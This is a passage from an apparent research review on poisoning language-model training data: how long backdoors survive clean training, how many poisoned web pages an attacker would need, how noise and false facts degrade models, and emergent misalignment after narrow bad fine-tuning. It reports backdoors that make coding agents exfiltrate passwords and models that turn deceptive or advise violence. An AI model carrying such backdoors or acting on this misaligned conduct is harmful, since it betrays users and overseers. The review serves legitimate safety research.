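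Other evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other three behaviours. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. The researchers planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured that brand.

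At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the planted text raised this share by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest pretrained model. After the same clean fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. These models are all small. The planted preference also has no trigger, so ordinary conversations may overwrite it more than they would a backdoor. Still, vulnerability after clean training does not always rise with model size.

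Graf and colleagues' results at their lowest poisoning rate, 0.001 percent, support the idea that the absolute amount of poisoned data matters. At that rate, the increase after pretraining was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. All the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed rate the largest trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

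### When clean training removes a backdoor

A backdoor fades slowly if the developer continues pretraining on clean text. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps and saw the German backdoor weaken roughly logarithmically, so each further equal loss took several times as much training as the one before. Three models that all started near 100 percent success lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been arranged, but three cases are too few to say which arrangement lasts longest.

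Training that targets the behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate below 30 percent. For Pythia, which had acquired it in pretraining, 2,000 examples cut the rate almost to zero.

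Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found the same with a more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. When they poisoned 2 percent of these refusals, or 90 examples, the models obeyed more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero in every model, both with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

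Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean preference training almost unchanged, although both teams took their preference data from the same public Anthropic dataset. The dataset contains pairs of answers in which the more harmless one is marked as better. A likely reason the backdoor survived is that these pairs had nothing to do with running commands, which is what it made agents do. The pairs were more relevant to Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor, which made models help with harmful requests, because the worse answer often did the same. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning could not penalise the harmful command either, because agents learn from their own attempts in that stage and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

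The same explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' results. Their safety training contradicted the backdoor for harmful requests, and that backdoor disappeared. The backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger survived, and the training had no examples that corrected it. The stage of the poisoning could also matter. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with 90 examples in fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents in pretraining. An association learned in so many contexts may be harder to overwrite.

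Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without contradicting it directly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that send a file of passwords to an attacker when a trigger appears in the code. They planted this behaviour in finished models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and every test prompt that contained the trigger produced it. Fine-tuning the models on clean records of agents fixing software reduced the backdoor's success rate to 8, 20 and 7 percent, with no consistent effect of model size. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks left it at 7, 20 and 8 percent.

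In that experiment, the clean fine-tuning used the same kind of task and format as the poisoned examples, so it could overwrite much of what the models had learned from them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning introduced the format that the backdoor needed. This may be why clean fine-tuning weakened the first backdoor and strengthened the second. Even the low rates that Zhan and colleagues measured would be dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger many times.

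However, targeted training does not always work. Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to behave badly after a trigger. These backdoors survived standard safety training, more often in larger models and in models that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

A backdoor with a low success rate after clean training may also still be present but inactive. Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training only deactivates it. They poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data with the same trigger, and found that the two attacks reinforced each other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, poisoning 5 percent of the preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, but it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

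This is weaker evidence for dormancy than it seems, because the preference data in those runs were poisoned from the start. The models never went through the clean preference training that supposedly left the backdoor dormant. The runs show that poisoned preference data can preserve or amplify an existing backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues came closer to a direct test with a Llama model that went through poisoned fine-tuning, then clean direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with poisoned preferences. The last stage did not revive the backdoor because, at least in that case, clean training had suppressed it too thoroughly.

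### From experiments to real training runs

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in a training set has to publish many more, because most web text never reaches the final dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of getting text in through comments on web pages. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5 percent of the pages with those comments passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get poisoned text into 250 documents.

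Even 250 of Graf and colleagues' comments, which averaged 37.5 words, would contain only a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the poisoned text, as some developers do to produce synthetic training data. The signal from gibberish disappeared, whereas about two-thirds of the claims about brands kept their meaning. The figures come from one set of filters and a simulation, and an attacker who controls whole pages would have a different chance of success.

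The figure of 250 documents also applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic training that turns the model into a chatbot. Hu and colleagues' command is more harmful, but it is still fixed text that a model can memorise. Neither team tested a backdoor that makes a coding agent insert a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it writes, and Hu and colleagues name this as an open problem.

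The models in these experiments are also far smaller than today's largest. The largest model poisoned from the start of pretraining in these studies had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about 23 times that size. Developers now often train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, but Souly and colleagues tested at most 40, and only in their two smaller models. If extra clean text weakens a backdoor slowly, the effect might show only in much longer training runs.

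In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They added harmless poison, such as triggers that switch the output language, to the pretraining data of every model. They also published the data and hundreds of checkpoints, so other researchers can test under more realistic conditions when such a backdoor appears and how long it lasts under trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

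## How random noise and false facts in training data lower a model's quality

Much of the corrupted text in training data has no trigger. Garbled characters, mismatched answers and false statements can affect how a model responds to ordinary prompts, so researchers study how fast its general quality falls as the amount of corruption grows.

### Random noise in pretraining

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with random tokens. These tokens imitated pages that software had decoded wrongly, and made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the data. The loss on clean text (the average of −log p that training minimises) was 0.2 percent higher with 5 percent noise than with none, and about 1 percent higher with 20 percent noise.

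Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it changes by a larger percentage than the loss does. If the clean loss were 3, a 1 percent rise would add 0.03 to it and raise perplexity by about 3 percent. That is still a small increase for a dataset in which one token in five is meaningless.

Ru and colleagues attribute the small drop in quality to the lack of overlap between noise and real text. Ordinary English almost never contains a run of random tokens, so learning about them hardly affects a model's predictions for English. Part of the drop also occurs because a model whose data is 20 percent noise trains on 20 percent less clean text in the same number of steps. The gap shrank when the team compared models trained on the same amount of clean text.

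Loss on clean text does not perfectly predict how useful a model is. On four text classification tests, a simple classifier using the models' internal features averaged 71.2 percent accuracy for models trained without noise and 71.3 percent for those trained with 20 percent noise. With 5 percent of a more regular noise, drawn mostly from one part of the vocabulary, it averaged 69.8 percent, even though this noise had raised the loss less than uniform noise. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

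Noise may also make training unstable. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports how often training diverged (the loss rose sharply instead of falling) when researchers inserted random tokens into documents from the Llama 4 training mixture. It made almost no difference to the divergence rate whether the inserted tokens were common or rare in clean text. Ru and colleagues saw no collapse even at 20 percent noise, but they used a small model and added the noise alongside the clean text rather than inside it.

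### A power law for lost quality

To find out how damage depends on dose, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at a range of poison rates. They define the relative increase in perplexity as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1,

where ε is the poison rate, measured in tokens, and P is a model's perplexity on clean text that it did not train on. A Δ of 0.05 means that perplexity is 5 percent higher. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule.

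The poison was either random bytes or French translations of English documents, placed in sample chats that contained a trigger, as in a backdoor experiment. But the team scored the models only on clean text, so Δ measures general damage.

The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, which is a straight line with slope a on a graph with logarithmic axes. C is the value of Δ that the formula gives when ε is 1. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

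The exponent decides how much a little noise matters. The table gives Δ as a percentage of C.

| Poison rate | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

For the same C, a poison rate of 1 percent does a thousand times as much damage when the exponent a is 0.5 as when it is 2. Filtering also helps less when a is smaller. Removing nine-tenths of the poison prevents 99 percent of the damage if a is 2, but only 68 percent if a is 0.5.

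In Ru and colleagues' results, quadrupling the noise from 5 to 20 percent made the rise in loss about five times as large. A power law with an exponent of 2 would have made it sixteen times as large, so the exponent in that range seems to be only a little above 1, although two rounded figures from one model size are not enough to establish a law.

When Halder and colleagues compared models at the end of their planned training, both the exponent a and C increased with model size. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as the rate shrinks. Under this formula, therefore, neither large nor small models are more robust at every poison rate.

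### Why a smooth problem gives a square

A non-integer exponent is surprising because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Consider a model with a single weight θ. Suppose its loss is ½θ² on clean data, which is lowest at θ = 0, and ½(θ − 1)² on poisoned data, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) · ½θ² + ε · ½(θ − 1)².

The slope of this expression is θ − ε, so the minimum is at θ = ε, and the weight moves in proportion to the poison rate. The clean loss there is ½ε², which grows with the square of the poison rate. The weight started at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change raises that loss very little.

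Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weights and call it the analyticity barrier. Their proof assumes that the training loss and test loss are both analytic (a strong form of smoothness), that the clean model is at a minimum of both, and that both curve upwards in every direction from that point. For small changes, Δ nearly equals the rise in loss, so Δ also grows with ε².

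Real training breaks at least one of these conditions, because developers stop before the loss reaches its minimum. The gradient is not yet zero at that point, so a small change in the weights can raise the loss in proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of 1. Losing the clean text that the poison replaces probably adds another increase proportional to ε. Over a limited range of doses, the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε² can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Such a sum could therefore explain a fitted exponent of, say, 1.3, unless the exponent stayed at 1.3 however small the dose became.

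### Heavy tails and truncation

Halder and colleagues obtain true non-integer exponents by combining heavy-tailed data with a learning procedure that truncates, or clips, extreme values. In heavy-tailed data, rare, extreme examples carry a substantial part of the information. Clipping limits the influence of any one example.

Suppose the chance that a clean value exceeds t is t^(−q), where a smaller q means a heavier tail, and the procedure clips all values at a level τ. Two errors then compete:

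- Clipping discards information from extreme clean values, which causes an error of about τ^(−(q−1)).
- Poisoned values can be as large as τ, and they make up a share ε of the data, so they cause an error of about ετ.

Raising the clipping level τ shrinks the clipping error but increases the poison error. The best τ is about ε^(−1/q), where the two errors are roughly equal. Each error is then about ε^(1−1/q), and since the loss grows with the square of the error, the exponent a is 2 − 2/q. Ignoring constant factors, with q = 2 and 1 percent poison, the best τ is 10, each error is about 0.1, and the damage is about 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent in the smooth case. As the tail gets thinner, q grows and a approaches 2.

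This calculation assumes plenty of data for every parameter. Halder and colleagues also solved a regression model in which each parameter receives only a few clean examples. A single poisoned example can then shift its parameter by about τ, because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The share of parameters affected is proportional to ε, so the damage from poison is about ετ², whereas with plenty of data it is (ετ)². Balancing this against the damage from clipping, which is now about τ^(−q), gives a = q/(q + 2). For q = 2, the exponent a is 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data, and in simulations it moved between these values as the amount of data per parameter changed.

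These exponents are proved for the regression model, using the best clipping level for each poison rate. Their link to language models is a hypothesis. Training adjusts weights quickly along directions in which the loss curves steeply and slowly along directions in which it is nearly flat. Halder and colleagues propose that stopping training after a certain time acts like clipping, because it leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned. Poison can shift the weights most in those directions, because the low curvature allows even a weak push to move them far.

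Halder and colleagues measured the curvature in a model with 168 million parameters and found that nearly flat directions were common enough to form a heavy tail. The rest of their argument depends on untested assumptions about how clean information and poison are spread across those directions, and on the experiments having happened to stop near the time when the competing effects balance. They offer this argument as a plausible mechanism, not an established explanation.

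The hypothesis fits the larger models better than the smaller ones. At any fixed training time, it predicts a sum of terms in ε and ε², so the exponent must lie between 1 and 2 if both terms raise the loss. It gives an exponent near 0 for small models only if each poison rate is evaluated at a different training time, but the experiments compared models at the same time. Halder and colleagues also expect the exponent to change at very small poison rates, so the fitted law may not hold for a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus.

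### Corrupted answers in fine-tuning

Models can keep random tokens apart from real text, but a bad answer to an ordinary question competes directly with good ones. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 examples. They corrupted 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the answers in one of four ways:

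- *Character reversal* spelled the whole answer backwards.
- *Word reversal* put the words in reverse order.
- *Irrelevant answers* came from other questions in the dataset.
- *Counterfactual answers* kept the requested form but contradicted the content, for example by listing the three smallest countries when the question asked for the largest.

The team then asked each model 2,018 new questions and used another language model to judge the answers. With 25 percent character reversal, nearly all answers were reversed and average accuracy fell almost to zero. With the same amount of word reversal, accuracy was about 45 percent. The team turned reversed answers back before scoring them, so low accuracy means that the models learned to write backwards but could not give correct answers that way. Scaria and colleagues blame tokenisation, because a word spelled backwards breaks into unfamiliar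 tokens, while reversing the word order leaves each word intact.

Two models seemed to resist 25 percent character reversal. The pretrained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 47.0 percent, and the instruction-tuned OLMo2 model with 1 billion scored 25.2 percent. But when their answers were reversed back for scoring, they shared fewer words with the correct answers than those of the most closely related models did. Perhaps these two models often wrote normal text, which the scoring step then reversed, and the judge could still read some of it.

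The lowest share of reversed examples tested was 25 percent, or about 2,800, so the experiment does not show how few are enough to cause the effect. It also does not explain why the reversal was so complete, since at that share a model that reproduced the training mixture would write backwards only about a quarter of the time. The uncorrupted baselines were the original instruction-tuned models, with no fine-tuning on the clean examples, so the extra fine-tuning may account for part of the drop.

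Irrelevant answers did much less harm in small amounts. Average accuracy was still about 80 percent when they made up a quarter of the data, and it fell gradually to zero as they replaced all of it. As with random labels, the effects of randomly mismatched answers probably largely cancel out. Counterfactual answers all follow one rule, which models learned more readily. Models followed it in about 70 percent of their answers, and accuracy stayed at about 25 percent even when the share of counterfactual answers was high.

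More capable models were better at learning to give counterfactual answers, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". Within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, larger models gave such answers more often, and Phi-4 Mini, which started with the highest accuracy, 96.6 percent, lost the most accuracy. A likely reason is that these wrong answers require knowledge, since a model can hardly swap the largest countries for the smallest without information about both.

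The size of the drop exaggerates the effect, because the weakest model started at 42.1 percent accuracy and had less to lose. The experiment shows that stronger models learn a consistent kind of falsehood more readily. Scaria and colleagues extend this finding to harmful instructions, but their counterfactual answers were designed to be wrong, not dangerous, so the experiment does not show whether stronger models also learn harmful conduct more readily.

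### Repeated false statements

False statements can also displace facts that a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on short texts about 52 facts. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other sources. All the false texts about a given fact gave the same wrong answer, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

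| Share of texts that were false | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

The share of answers that were neither correct nor the planted falsehood mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent, so the models moved from the correct answer to the planted one rather than simply becoming less certain. The change was often sudden, after long periods of stability. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

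When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or about 4,000 texts at four per step and 77 per fact. A full run of 12,000 steps with 10 percent false texts contained slightly more false texts per fact, about 90, but also about 830 true ones, and the planted answer appeared less than 10 percent of the time. The number of false texts cannot explain this difference on its own. True statements about the same fact seem to counteract the false ones, unlike clean text in the backdoor experiments, which almost never mentions the trigger.

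In tests by Churina and colleagues, training on misinformation damaged more than the models' knowledge of the targeted facts, although the researchers conclude that it can overwrite facts without lowering overall performance. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply after training on false texts but only modestly after the same training on true ones. When asked to justify a planted answer, models gave fluent but false explanations early in training. Later they kept the wrong answer and produced repetitive loops or fragments. Scores on tests of truthfulness and of preferences for helpful, harmless answers mostly held steady, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the damage. However, the training corpus contained only texts about the tested facts, and mixing in ordinary text might have protected the models' other abilities.

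### Why these doses are so large

The doses in these experiments run from 1 percent to 100 percent, whereas the 250 documents that implanted a simple backdoor made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. The doses differ partly because researchers measure the effects differently. A backdoor test uses only prompts with the trigger, while perplexity is averaged over clean text, which doesn't contain it. If the power law held at such a low rate and C were 1, the 250 documents would raise perplexity by 0.00016 percent with an exponent of 1, and by 0.13 percent with an exponent of 0.5. Chance differences between training runs could easily hide either change. Halder and colleagues chose higher poison rates than backdoor researchers use because they were measuring overall degradation.

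Corruption without a trigger also meets more resistance, from other random errors or from true answers to the same questions.

The percentages also refer to different things. Halder and colleagues' poison rate is a share of all pretraining tokens, while Churina and colleagues' is a share of the texts about 52 facts. Half of all statements about one fact could be a tiny part of a web-scale corpus. This may be why Zhang and colleagues could make chatbots favour a false fact, without any trigger, by poisoning only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data.

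A model could be especially easy to mislead about an obscure subject, because a few false pages might outnumber the true ones. *Layer of Truth* found specialised facts harder to displace than common ones, but it did not test the effect of this kind of scarcity. The researchers set the ratio of true to false texts themselves, so no fact was short of true statements as an obscure one would be on the web.

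## How narrow bad examples in fine-tuning change general conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, the broad harmful conduct that narrow bad examples can cause. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money.

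The misalignment rate was 20 percent on eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the team chose those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 percent, a better estimate of how often such questions produce misaligned answers.

The team used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so learning to write code was not enough to cause it. The team also did not find the effect after training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. However, Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the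 training prompts, so an innocent explanation for the bad code weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### From bad code to bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code did, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

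Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this, because training on obvious errors made some of the model's answers absurd, and the grader counted those as incoherent rather than misaligned. Still, removing only the obvious errors from a dataset would not have prevented the misalignment.

Loss of safety training does not fully explain emergent misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, they suggest that training draws on an idea of harmful conduct that the model already has.

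### The persona account

A model learns to imitate all the kinds of author in its pretraining text, from careful doctors to swindlers. Researchers call a consistent character of this kind a persona. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a harmful persona the model learned in pretraining, because that persona makes the bad answers more probable and so lowers the training loss. The persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

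A simplified calculation shows why this could be an easy way to fit the data. Suppose that a model mixes a helpful persona H with a harmful persona B, and that training updates the odds between them by Bayes' rule:

odds of B after training = odds of B before training × product over all examples of p_B(answer) / p_H(answer),

where p_B and p_H are the probabilities that each persona gives to the training answer. If the odds of B start at one to a million, and each bad answer is twice as probable under B as under H, then 20 examples bring the odds to about even. Real fine-tuning takes small gradient steps and does not follow this rule, so the number 20 is not a prediction. But the calculation shows how a change in one existing quantity could account for every training example. To learn a narrow rule instead, such as writing insecure code but staying helpful otherwise, the model would also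 have to learn where the bad behaviour stops.

Some experiments support the idea that the narrow rule is harder to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper, also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run learned the advice as well as the others while staying clearly better aligned on other questions. But the team varied only the schedule, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

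The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, most of which are inactive at any one time. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote.

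Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned without fine-tuning, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The team had picked these features for their effect on misalignment, so steering was partly bound to work. The stronger evidence is that the same features worked in models trained on different subjects, and that the activity of the toxic persona alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

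After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned other characters in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". In other models, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads (the parallel units of the attention mechanism) by how much they contributed to misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in every fine-tuned model.

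### Generalisation without harm

If fine-tuning selects a persona, harmless examples should be able to select one too. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on old-fashioned names for birds, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which they fine-tuned a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, marked with formatting tags and mixed with ordinary data. The model became broadly misaligned when the tags were present. A filter that checks each example for harmful content would probably not have removed these facts.

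*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on answers from an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. The training answers covered one subject, but the models showed the same trait when asked about others. The evil trait carried over more weakly than the other two, so harmful conduct does not seem to spread unusually easily.

How far a trait spreads depends on the persona a model has during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned bad behaviour under a prompt that gave them a character, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. The bad behaviour was much less confined to the prompt in models that had first learned to answer under it as they would by default. For cheating on tasks to earn a reward, the measure of confinement fell from 18.5 points to about zero with the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 with the competitor.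 The usual experiments train a model in its default role, which may be one reason the effects spread so widely.

The spread can also be fairly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training could change all of a model's layers, the rate of a trait on the training subject often predicted its rate on other subjects.

### Evidence against a single evil persona

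A model with one general evil persona should misbehave on all sorts of questions, but fine-tuned models misbehave more on some than on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the pattern depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. They took 822 prompts from real chats and measured each one's distance from the training prompts as

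d = 1 − cos(a, c),

where a is the original model's activation for the test prompt and c is its average activation for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The figure is somewhat flattering, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. However, the pattern appeared in many layers.

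Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona, but a weaker version of the persona account still fits this result. An instruction to be evil applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning may strengthen a persona mostly in situations like those in the training data. The persona would then explain the kind of answer the model gives, with distance explaining which questions elicit it.

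The format of the examples also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as program code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 percent on average.

They also tested the claim that all misaligned models share one internal "misalignment direction", the average difference between a model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

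Different kinds of bad data may therefore work through different mechanisms. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that restricting the implicated features during fine-tuning prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training. Misalignment therefore commonly arises through these features, but it can apparently arise in other ways too.

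### How many bad examples are enough

A model needs far fewer bad examples to start obeying harmful requests than to become misaligned on ordinary questions. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples could undo a chatbot's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists later attacks that used 100 malicious examples on other models and 340 on GPT-4. Souly and colleagues implanted their backdoor for harmful requests with about 20 poisoned examples, the fewest in recent work.

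Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Their test first detected emergent misalignment at 25 percent (1,500 examples) for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 percent (4,500 examples) for insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent (300 examples), although the misalignment score was still zero.

Smaller datasets can be enough to cause misalignment if they contain only bad examples. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples at a time. Saxena used 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models repeatedly during training, which shows how many examples a model had processed before it became misaligned.

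| Experiment | Model | Bad examples | Result on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 of insecure code | 4.0% misaligned |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 of subtle misinformation | 29.2% misaligned |
| Saxena | Three models, 8–14 billion parameters | 1,247 of harmful medical advice | 9.5–23.5% misaligned |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,024 of insecure code | No significant misalignment yet |

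The teams used different questions and scoring rules, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the two Llama results come from the same experiment, and they show that the content of 1,000 examples can matter more than their number. None of the teams looked for the smallest dataset that has this effect, so the minimum could be well below 1,000.

Standard questions can also fail to reveal the change when every training example is bad. In another test, Saxena added to each medical training prompt a request to answer between two formatting tags. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to at most 1.0 percent of questions without the request, but to between 12.2 and 22.8 percent of questions with it.

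### Models and settings that show little effect

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is much less common in open models than the first report might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs. Three other models showed the effect in one run.

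The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. But insecure code causes less misalignment than bad advice, so the result may reflect that dataset more than how small models behave in general. Bad medical advice misaligned all three of Saxena's models, which had at most 14 billion parameters.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size when they tested eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated

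Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the rate of the behaviour. Δ is 0 if fine-tuning changes nothing and 1 if the model always misbehaves afterwards. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two newest models in the group were the least affected, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer. The team used LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, these matrices changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may be why its behaviour barely changed. Gemma-4's average shift was low, but its shift for deception was 0.425. If a model's answers were deceptive half the time before training, a shift of that size would add about 21 percentage points. The team trained each combination only once. Both models have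 about 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest closed models.

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5 percent of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering the learning rate to 0.03 times the usual setting, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the task after eight training steps of 128 examples each, before any significant misalignment appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, so if two datasets produce different rates of misalignment at the same learning rate, the model may just have learned one of them more thoroughly.

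Betley and colleagues also created a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, that was meant to cause misalignment. It caused no measurable misalignment in any of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues tested. They chose learning rates that kept the answers coherent, so a higher rate might have given a different result.

### Incoherent answers and odd data

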